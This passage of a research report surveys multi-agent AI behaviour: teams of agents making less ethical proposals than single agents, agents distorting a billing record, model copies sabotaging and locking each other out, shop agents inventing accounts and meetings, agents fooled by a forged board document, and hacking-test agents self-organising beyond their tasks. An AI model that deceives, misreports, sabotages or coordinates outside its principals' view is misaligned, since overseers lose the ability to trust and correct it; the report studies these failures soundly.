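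Refusals account for about 22% of the ethics gap, because an agent that refuses a task gets a perfect ethics score. Single agents led by 2.92 points on the original seven-point scale, and by 2.27 after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. The researchers also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals without telling them which kind of system had written each one. On the scale of 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave the organisations 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, a smaller difference than the grader's 0.42 and 0.85 but in the same direction.

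### Why the organisations behaved worse

Judging by the agents' records, there seem to be two causes. Dividing a job narrows what each agent thinks about. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or making financial projections, did their part without considering what it was for. A single agent working on the whole problem always considered the ethics. In the news task, single agents usually combined a language model with fixed rules that filtered out suspicious articles, while teams mostly used a language model alone, with no explicit safeguard.

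The agents that did object often had no effect. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. An agent that refused to take part dropped out of the conversation, and the others finished the proposal without it. In the software teams, by contrast, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and sign off. In one run, an agent working on the news system devised a way to maximise misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had itself written a more balanced method but approved the request without mentioning the conflict.

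Psychologists call a similar pattern in people diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes somebody else will act. Reading the records can suggest such a cause, but to prove it the researchers would have to change one part of the organisation, such as how much of the problem each agent sees, and measure the effect.

In the consultancy, the researchers did vary the organisations' structure. They sampled 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy, some flat and some with everyone connected to a central agent. Structure made little difference. The share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more, and a smaller share raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. When every agent was told to ignore ethics, single agents refused more often than organisations in the consultancy. In the sepsis task, single agents wouldn't discharge patients whose lives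 were in danger, while organisations were more willing to comply.

Shen and colleagues chose scenarios in which profit conflicts with ethics, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate how often teams would misbehave on ordinary work. They claim only that there are realistic cases where a model keeps to its standards alone but not in a team.

### Newer and other models

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how far organisations were above or below single agents.

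| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly closed the ethics gap between single agents and organisations, and the organisations also lost nearly all of their business advantage. This supports the suspicion that much of the advantage had come from proposals that a more careful team wouldn't make. In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both single agents and organisations by about 0.21, so the gap didn't change.

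The averages also don't show that some Opus 4.5 organisations still produced proposals with very low ethics scores on two consultancy scenarios, one about an election and one about a car factory.

Results for other models varied. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores with or without a team, so working in a team could not lower them much further. Single agents running on GPT-5-mini got better business results than the organisations, whose members often failed to send emails or format them correctly. The OpenAI models had not been trained on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. The difference between single agents and organisations then appeared in only some scenarios, including the loan case. A team can therefore look no worse than its members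 because they behave ethically, because they already behave badly on their own, or because they are too disorganised to finish their work.

### A simulated service company

In *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan describes a team of agents that produced a false record although no agent set out to deceive. He simulated a service company with email, work orders and a billing system. Five agents ran operations, finance, customer service, engineering and risk. A hospital customer had an outage, and the company's contract required it to give a credit and open a review if the outage lasted too long. A clock in the billing system timed the outage.

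Evidence about the cause of the delay arrived over several rounds. The finance agent blamed "release timing" and left out the decision to hold an approval, which had caused the delay. The engineering agent read that note and wrote an account that didn't mention the hold. The operations agent then relied on engineering's account when it updated the work order. By round six the company's record no longer contained the cause, the billing system contained a false entry, and the clock had stopped even though the outage had lasted long enough to trigger the credit.

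All five agents had seen the decisive evidence in round five, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the record. A single agent working through the same scenario did not make this mistake. Krishnan thinks that each agent shortened the story to fit its own job, and that later agents built on the shortened version. Pressure from management made no difference.

He also describes the attempts that did not produce the failure. When the scenario looked like a test of honesty, the agents were careful. When the evidence came early or all the agents could edit the same memo, the record stayed accurate. Because he kept adjusting the set-up until the failure appeared, the result is evidence that such a failure can happen, but not of how often it does. The attempt with the shared memo also suggests that the failure depends on agents passing summaries to each other, since agents working from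 one document did not have to rely on each other's summaries.

A small experiment points in the other direction. *Differences in Alignment Behaviour between Single-Agent and Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a simulated plane crash in which agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 had to keep ten people alive on an island. A single agent took command in nearly 70% of its actions, ranking the survivors and giving orders without asking them. Teams of three sometimes left hard decisions to the survivors, such as who should get water first, but they also repeated each other's work and once contradicted each other about who was alive. The experimenters ran each version only three times and say that chance or their own set-up could explain the differences.

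### Copies with incompatible orders

The teams described so far each had a common goal. Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting orders. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran the test 120 times with each model. It had seen similar behaviour in real use.

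All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work, protect their own and hide what they were doing, and their methods became more aggressive over time. Anthropic recorded whether each run ended with one agent locking the others out, with all but one giving up, with a truce that everyone accepted, or not at all.

| Model | How the runs ended |
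| :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes with a lockout that the agents later reversed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after a lockout |

In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents explained their conflicting orders, removed the harmful code they had written, apologised and asked a person to decide. The older models mostly did not consider that the other agents might simply have different instructions. The 98% figure reflects only how the runs ended. In some of them one agent had already used force, which would have mattered if the server had been serving customers.

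A peaceful ending also isn't always what the principals would want. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a contest between the languages. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and reminded itself not to get caught. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. The agents avoided a destructive fight, but they did so by settling a question that their principals should have decided. The group had become harder to correct, in the sense described earlier, even though its members behaved politely.

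The test gave the agents an unusual amount of power over a shared machine. A company could prevent much of this damage by limiting what each agent can change, regardless of the model's character, but this would not help the agents notice that their orders conflict.

### Would better agents be enough?

Newer models often behaved better in groups, which is a reason for optimism. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap in 11 of the 12 tasks, with the ten consultancy tasks taken together, and Mythos 5 ended almost every conflict over the server with a truce. Mythos 5 also did far better than other models at sharing facts in the group decisions described earlier. If this continues, much of the problem could disappear as models improve.

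Anthropic is less hopeful, concluding that neither greater intelligence nor better alignment of individual agents naturally produces coordination. Its results only partly support this. Mythos models often locked other agents out before they made peace, so their greater skill also let them use force sooner. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts in the game project by hardly working together. But the older models did worst in the server test, which would be hard to reconcile with a stronger claim that coordination doesn't improve with better models.

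As with the vending agents, these comparisons can't separate the effects of greater ability and different training. The distinction matters because an ability to reason about other agents might come with general progress, while a willingness to defer to people in a conflict probably has to be taught. Opus 4.5's result in the news task suggests that even what a model is taught may not carry over to every kind of team. In both the news and sepsis tasks, the harm becomes visible only as the work proceeds, whereas a request to exploit borrowers looks wrong from the start. That difference doesn't explain the failure in the news task by itself, because the gap closed in the sepsis task.

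Krishnan's simulation raises a different doubt, that training agents to follow their instructions more exactly could make some failures worse. His agents failed because each did its own job faithfully but no more, and nobody's instructions included keeping the whole record true. He suggests giving one agent that responsibility. A later section covers remedies of this kind.

Better single agents might also reduce the need for teams. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a company gains little by adding agents to a job that one can already do well, and a job done by one agent can't go wrong through poor coordination. But companies are likely to respond by giving agents larger jobs. A swarm of 45 agents can search 15 projects at once, while one agent would have to search them one after another. Even if each new model replaces some of today's teams, people will probably keep using teams for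 jobs that are still too large for one agent, and mistakes in those jobs are also the hardest for a person to check.

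## Trials of real businesses run by agents

The agents in the previous section worked in simulations or on servers that researchers controlled. A real business also has customers who can leave, employees with legal rights, and financial losses that can't be reset. Few operators have published results from trials in real businesses, and most of the published trials involved Andon Labs, which makes the simulated test Vending-Bench. The best agents earn large profits in Vending-Bench, but the shop and the café that Andon Labs opened in 2026 have both lost money.

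### An office shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, kept notes and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without the agent knowing.

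The shop lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal objects too, and Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

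Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. If a shop buys an item for $8 and lists it at $10, a 25% discount brings the price down to $7.50, a loss of 50 cents per sale. Claudius agreed that the discount was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and threatened to find another supplier when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. It went back to normal after recording in its notes a made-up meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, but acknowledges that parts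 of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack.

### New tools, rules and a managing agent

Anthropic thought better tools and clearer instructions would fix many of these mistakes. It tried them in a second phase and published the results in December 2025 in another report called *Project Vend* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced the older model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers' websites, keep customer records and collect payment before it placed an order. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks mostly disappeared.

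One of the most effective changes was a rule requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery date before answering a request for a new product. In the first phase, it had answered with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Under the rule, prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A full refund on a $10 item costs the shop $10, which cancels the savings from avoiding four 25% discounts on such items.

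Anthropic concluded that the manager wasn't much help and might have been a hindrance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits the newer models and tools with the profit. The second half of the title refers to nights when Claudius and Cash kept sending each other excited messages until morning. Cash was also careless with numbers. In one message it gave the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too small.

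Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and so shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. A third agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius helped because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

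The manager's effect is hard to isolate because Anthropic kept changing the model, the tools and the instructions during the trial. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

Anthropic put the system through a harder test by letting reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run it in their newsroom. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco*, they talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5. They also deceived Cash, the agent added as a manager, with a fake document in which the company's board suspended Cash's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed the document on, and Cash accepted it after the two agents discussed it.

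The vending business has continued since then. In June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said he didn't think people could run it much better, but he gave no sales figures. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a test in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent requests to an agent called Vendo. Vendo refused to buy firearms, even when one journalist forged a letter on hotel stationery to make a request look official. But with dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases that it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the goods were due.

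### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop selling books, games and home decorations, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna had $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and on Claude Fable 5 by July. It ordered goods, set prices, planned shifts, interviewed about 20 people and hired two full-time workers.

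People still do a lot of the work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that an automatic system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab to violations.

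Thirteen days after the opening, Andon Labs published *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name that claimed growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna also expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They were right, and after five months the $100,000 had shrunk to just over $60,000, as etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for using its models.

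The true loss is probably larger than $40,000. If the revenue went into Luna's account, the account paid out about $60,000 in five months. Rent at $7,500 a month and $20,000 for AI add up to $57,500, which leaves only $2,500 for wages and stock. Two full-time workers at $20 an hour would cost about $35,000, so Andon Labs must be paying some of these costs from other funds. With those wages, the total is $92,500, more than $70,000 above the shop's revenue, not counting goods.

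Some of this loss has little to do with the agent's decisions. If the shop keeps 50 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it needs sales of $15,000 a month to cover the rent alone, but its sales averaged about $4,000. A skilled human manager might not have closed that gap either.

Luna did make poor decisions, however. It charged $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25. An SFGate reporter found the shop empty of customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and had to order a soft drink from Luna over a telephone, although a clerk was at the counter. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a decent manager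 because it was flexible when employees needed time off.

Luna was too flexible with one employee, who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and the problem went on for months. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. In another case, an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded no issue.

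Petersson says a human boss would probably have dismissed the late worker much sooner, and that Luna wasn't more ruthless than a person. But etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched for violations themselves. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the store and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI system wrote that summary, so it is weaker evidence than the lab's own records would be.

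### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with an agent called Mona as manager. Mona ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of a little over $21,000. Baristas made the coffee and served customers, while Mona handled hiring, ordering and scheduling and sent instructions to the staff through Slack. Much of the setup went well. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised the jobs, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

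Mona handled the daily ordering badly. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of an order for 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff complained, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

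Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window. When the record of an old order no longer fits, the agent forgets that it placed the order. This explains the repeated purchases better than it explains the eggs, a mistake Mona could have avoided by checking what equipment the kitchen had.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees. Willison objects that experiments like this take up the time of outsiders who never agreed to take part. The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, according to Petersson.

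Early reports on the café's finances differed widely. PYMNTS described a boom, citing earnings of 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) in two weeks. Landymore, a few weeks into the trial, thought Mona was driving the café out of business. By then sales had passed $5,700, and less than $5,000 of the budget remained. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) adds that much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs, so neither the early sales nor the early spending was a good guide to the café's later performance.

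The November results are clearer. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. Even at $10 each, ten purchases would bring in $100 a day, less than a third of the average in the first two weeks. With so little of the budget left in May and wages to pay since then, Andon Labs has probably had to put in more money.

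Mona's decision to stop ordering fresh food helps to explain the decline. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) lists avocado toast, ham and cheese sandwiches and cinnamon buns on the June menu. Over the summer, Mona stopped ordering fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, reports that the only food left in November was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. One barista said that groups of office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. Andon Labs had by then moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI, but this had not solved the problem.

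Cutting waste to zero is a mistake because it can also cut profit. Suppose the café buys ten buns for 10 kronor each and sells six of them for 40 each. It throws four away but still makes 140 kronor, and some of those six customers also buy coffee. If it buys no buns, it wastes nothing but makes none of this money. The agent's records would show every bun thrown away but not the customers who left because there were no buns, whereas a human manager behind the counter would have seen them leave.

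### A start-up and a village

The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed his office start-up, HurumoAI, with agents as executives and employees. They sometimes reported progress on work that nobody had done. These reports stayed in the agents' memory, so the agents could later treat false claims as established facts. Once, the agents exchanged 150 messages about an outing that nobody had planned. One agent managed a human intern. At last report, the company had no revenue.

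Ratliff was both the founder and the narrator, so he had a reason to choose the most entertaining episodes. But the memory problem he describes resembles problems in other trials. Claudius recovered from its identity crisis by writing down a meeting that hadn't happened, and Vendo recorded purchases it hadn't made. An agent that relies on its notes can't easily tell a false entry from a true one.

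The AI Village is an experiment rather than a business. It gives agents a shared goal, such as raising money for charity, along with a group chat and a computer each. The public can watch the agents work, so outsiders don't have to rely on the operator's choice of anecdotes. Public attention also makes the results harder to interpret, because people may donate to an AI fundraiser out of curiosity, just as customers may visit a café because an AI runs it.

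### Which failures needed more than one agent

Most of the expensive mistakes in these trials could have happened with a single agent.

| Failure | Trial | Likely origin |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Selling metal cubes below cost | Project Vend, first phase | One agent |
| Forgetting the attendance policy | San Francisco shop | One agent's memory |
| Ordering unneeded supplies | Stockholm café | One agent's memory and judgement |
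| Invented progress reports | HurumoAI | One agent, with a risk of spreading through messages |
| Approving the onion contract | Project Vend, second phase | One agent, and a second that didn't stop it |
| Accepting a fake board decision | *Wall Street Journal* newsroom | Both agents |
| Long exchanges about nothing useful | Project Vend and HurumoAI | Interaction |

Only the long exchanges clearly required more than one agent, because each reply gave the other agent a reason to write again. The business pays for every message its agents read and write. In a business like the café, where the model often costs as much as the day's sales, a night of conversation could use up a day's revenue.

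The fake board decision is more serious, because the manager was supposed to limit the damage when a customer fooled Claudius. Instead, Claudius's message made the claim seem to come from inside the company. The onion contract was a simpler failure, because the second agent had the same gap in its knowledge as the first. A manager running on a different model might have caught the problem, though a lawyer or a list of banned contracts would have been more reliable.

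The table's last column is uncertain for Andon Labs' own businesses. Lichtenberg reports that each has a lead agent with subagents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Mona's forgotten orders could therefore have come from the lead agent's limited memory, as Petersson's colleague suggested, or from a purchasing agent that passed on an incomplete summary. Public reports describe "Mona" and "Luna" as single agents, so they don't distinguish between these causes. The records of the agents' messages would show which explanation is right.

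### Missing comparisons and interested operators

Claudius made up a payment account, so an agent in charge of real sales can make this kind of mistake. One shop can't show how often such mistakes happen, or whether a person would have done better. Many new cafés and shops lose money under human managers. To measure the agent's contribution, Andon Labs would need to give a person the same budget, premises and staff, and ideally repeat the trial in several places.

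The existing trials can't serve as controls for each other either. Luna and Mona differ in model, country and type of business, so comparing them provides little evidence about Claude and Gemini. Project Vend comes closest to a comparison because the same shop ran with and without a manager, but too much else changed. A cheaper method is to replay a recorded decision with different agents, as Andon Labs did when it tested seven leading models on the late employee's case. Operators could likewise test whether a managing agent helps by replaying customers' requests with and without it.

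The operators also have interests that may shape their accounts. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to its agents, and opened a waiting list. Petersson is therefore also promoting the company's product when he claims that people could hardly beat his vending machines and forecasts that agents are about two years from being able to run something like Walmart. But Andon Labs also presents itself as a safety company, and embarrassing failures help it in that role. It published many of the stories about eggs, onions and late employees, alone or with Anthropic, which makes deliberate concealment less likely but doesn't make the selection representative.

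Anthropic openly reported its shop's losses and wrote that it would not hire Claudius. But it sells the model that ran the shop, so it has an incentive to present the failures as fixable, and it attributed most of them to things it expected to fix. The second phase partly supported that expectation, but the *Wall Street Journal* test suggests that the agents remained easy to manipulate. Reporters have an incentive to emphasize failures, because an AI that buys eggs for a kitchen without a stove makes a better story than one that gets a seating permit.

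Petersson's claim that these businesses have no human decision-makers is the one that most needs checking. People approved Claudius's purchases, took the company back from a customer whom Claudius had declared its chief executive, and reminded Luna to look for its own attendance policy. Andon Labs could make the claim testable by publishing a log of every intervention and full accounts, including rent, wages and the cost of the models. Readers could then see how much of each business the agent ran, and whether interventions became rarer as the models improved.

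## What has been observed in real use

The shops and cafés in the previous section were trials to see what agents would do. Other evidence comes from events that nobody staged for that purpose, recorded in price records, court cases, public posts and incident logs. Such events can prove that something happens outside an experiment. But nobody held the other circumstances constant, so investigators have to infer the cause afterwards, some with much better records than others.

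### Petrol stations in Germany

The strongest evidence that software can weaken competition in a real market comes from German petrol stations, and it predates language-model agents. Since 2013 the stations have had to report every price change to a public database, and software that sets prices automatically became widely available around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the database to study how the software affected margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

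The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from how each station set its prices. A station that uses pricing software tends to change prices more often, in smaller steps, and to react faster to its rivals. When several of these measures changed sharply at about the same time, the researchers counted the station as an adopter.

Stations with no rival nearby did not earn higher margins after adopting. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted and rose if both did. A 2020 draft of the study estimated that rise at 28%. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be a little over 2 cents, which few drivers would notice.

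Better demand estimates alone would not explain this pattern, because stations without rivals should then have gained as well. Stations might also adopt software when they expect a good year, so the researchers relied on adoption decisions by brand headquarters, which depend little on conditions in any one town. In the 2020 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as expected if the programs were slowly learning not to undercut each other.

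However, an update from the software's supplier could also explain the delay. The researchers couldn't inspect the programs or force one of them to cut its price, as experimenters did with Q-learning. The evidence that margins rose is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the programs had learned to collude.

### Software that recommends rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. The US Justice Department and several states, which could read the company's own documents, sued it in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and that the software used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied breaking the law. The government's case didn't depend on programs learning to collude, because the landlords' information allegedly passed through one company that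 served them all.

Much of the litigation has ended in settlements. The Justice Department proposed one in November 2025 that would require RealPage to stop using rivals' private data to recommend current rents, to train its models on private data only if it is at least a year old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. In a separate class action, more than two dozen companies agreed to pay over $140 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager.

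Settlements do not establish whether the software raised rents or by how much. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), found that buildings using such software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad times, as a competent pricing tool should. But their model of the market fit the data better when they assumed that landlords using the same software set rents jointly, and they estimated that joint pricing added about $25 a month per apartment. The estimate depends on their assumptions about how tenants choose apartments, so it is weaker evidence than documents describing which data the landlords shared.

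### The flash crash

The US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the flash crash of 6 May 2010 in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Neither collusion nor pooled data explains the crash. Traders were already nervous that afternoon when an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

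Fast trading programs bought many of these contracts and resold them within seconds, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This trading counted toward the volume that the selling program used to decide how much to sell. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If the fast traders raised the volume to 30,000 by passing contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 2,700, even though no more outside buyers had appeared. Prices began to recover after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

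The regulators could reconstruct these steps because the exchange recorded each trade and the account behind it. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used the same kind of record to show that the fast traders behaved much as they had on the days before, so the crash didn't require any program to malfunction. Even with these records, the explanation kept changing. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

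### What carries over to language-model agents

Margins at the petrol stations rose when both rivals used pricing software, which is a real example of a danger that pricing experiments with language models suggest. The stations' software apparently took about a year to change the market, whereas the language models in experiments charged high prices almost from the start, so language-model agents could raise prices sooner. But companies often replace their models, so agents may not have time to learn habits that take a year to form.

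The rent cases are a warning about common suppliers. Many businesses will run their agents on models from the same few companies, and these agents may recommend similar prices because copies of a model tend to reason alike. This could happen even if the supplier never shares one customer's data with another, so limits on pooled data, like those in the RealPage settlement, wouldn't prevent it. However, language-model agents leave better evidence than petrol stations' pricing programs, which produce only prices. If an agent proposes a minimum price to a rival, it does so in words that a court can read.

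The flash crash shows how ordinary rules can amplify each other's effects at high speed. Language-model agents take seconds to act rather than thousandths of a second, which gives people or monitoring software more time to respond. But the selling program followed a rule that anyone could have checked in advance, and nobody can check a language model's behavior that way. The market also had an operator that could pause trading, whereas nobody can pause all trading among agents that use email and many different websites.

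### A social network for agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where AI agents write the posts. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of the site's network, it resembles Reddit, with topical sections, comments and votes, and its interface limits direct participation by people. Moltbook grew out of a community of OpenClaw users. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running personal agents. Some early posts attracted wide attention, including those about "Crustafarianism", a mock religion concerned with memory and identity. *Form Without Function* cites a Reuters report that Meta bought the site in March.

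Many people took the posts as a glimpse of what agents do when left to themselves. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. As in human networks, a few accounts did most of the writing, and short chains of contacts linked most of the others. But the agents barely conversed. Posts received about eight comments on average, but 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of popular templates. Holtz calls his draft preliminary and says that an AI assistant helped heavily with the analysis and writing.

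It is also unclear how many of the posts the agents wrote on their own. The site did little to check whether an agent or a person controlled an account. The security company Wiz, which found the site's database exposed, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, an average of nearly 90 each. *Let There Be Claws* concludes that public records can't show how much people prompted the agents.

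*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to estimate how many accounts on the site act autonomously. OpenClaw wakes its agents at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post at a steady rhythm, and a person who steps in will disturb it. By this test, about 15% of active accounts looked autonomous, 55% looked as though people were influencing them, and the rest fell in between. None of the six most famous stories on the site started with a clearly autonomous account.

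Timing is an imperfect clue to human involvement. A technical fault can disturb an agent's posting rhythm, and an agent that posts regularly may still be following its owner's instructions, for example to found a religion. The figures also describe accounts rather than individual posts. Even so, they are a strong reason not to use Moltbook's best-known posts as evidence of what agents want.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook, which by then had over two million registered agents, as a society without human users. It found that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to the agents they dealt with. In the conformity experiments, by contrast, a majority could hold a group to an opinion that its members didn't favour. The two results may be compatible, because the experiments showed each agent everyone else's opinion, while an agent on Moltbook usually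 read a few posts, left a comment and moved on. Human prompting makes the comparison harder, since an agent whose owner tells it what to post has little opportunity to be influenced by others.

### How 1,200 separate agents became a group

The incidents of summer 2026 are better evidence about agents acting together, because investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning. They happened during tests, but the tests measured individual hacking ability and nobody intended the agents to cooperate. In the 2025 espionage campaign involving Claude, by contrast, people planned the operation and directed the agents.

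In July, OpenAI gave several of its models difficult hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next, using more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

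On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had written nearly 1,200 messages on this improvised message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it. The agent that started it didn't know that others had started a separate board five hours before, so the behaviour arose more than once. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first such message to 12 May, during training.

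The agents soon organised their work. The founder passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of other agents. The table describes some of the practices METR found.

| Practice | How it worked | How well it worked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Assigning tasks | The newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments while active, and recipients often passed parts on | 9 of 30 agents sampled had received work that began with it |
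| Holds and vetoes | Agents asked others to wait, or invited objections before a risky step | Often respected, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections |
| Personal mailboxes | Agents set up places for messages addressed to them | The first received nothing; a later version spread as others copied it |
| Signed messages | Agents proved who had written a message, after one had impersonated another by mistake | At least 19 agents took part, but some trusted signatures without checking |

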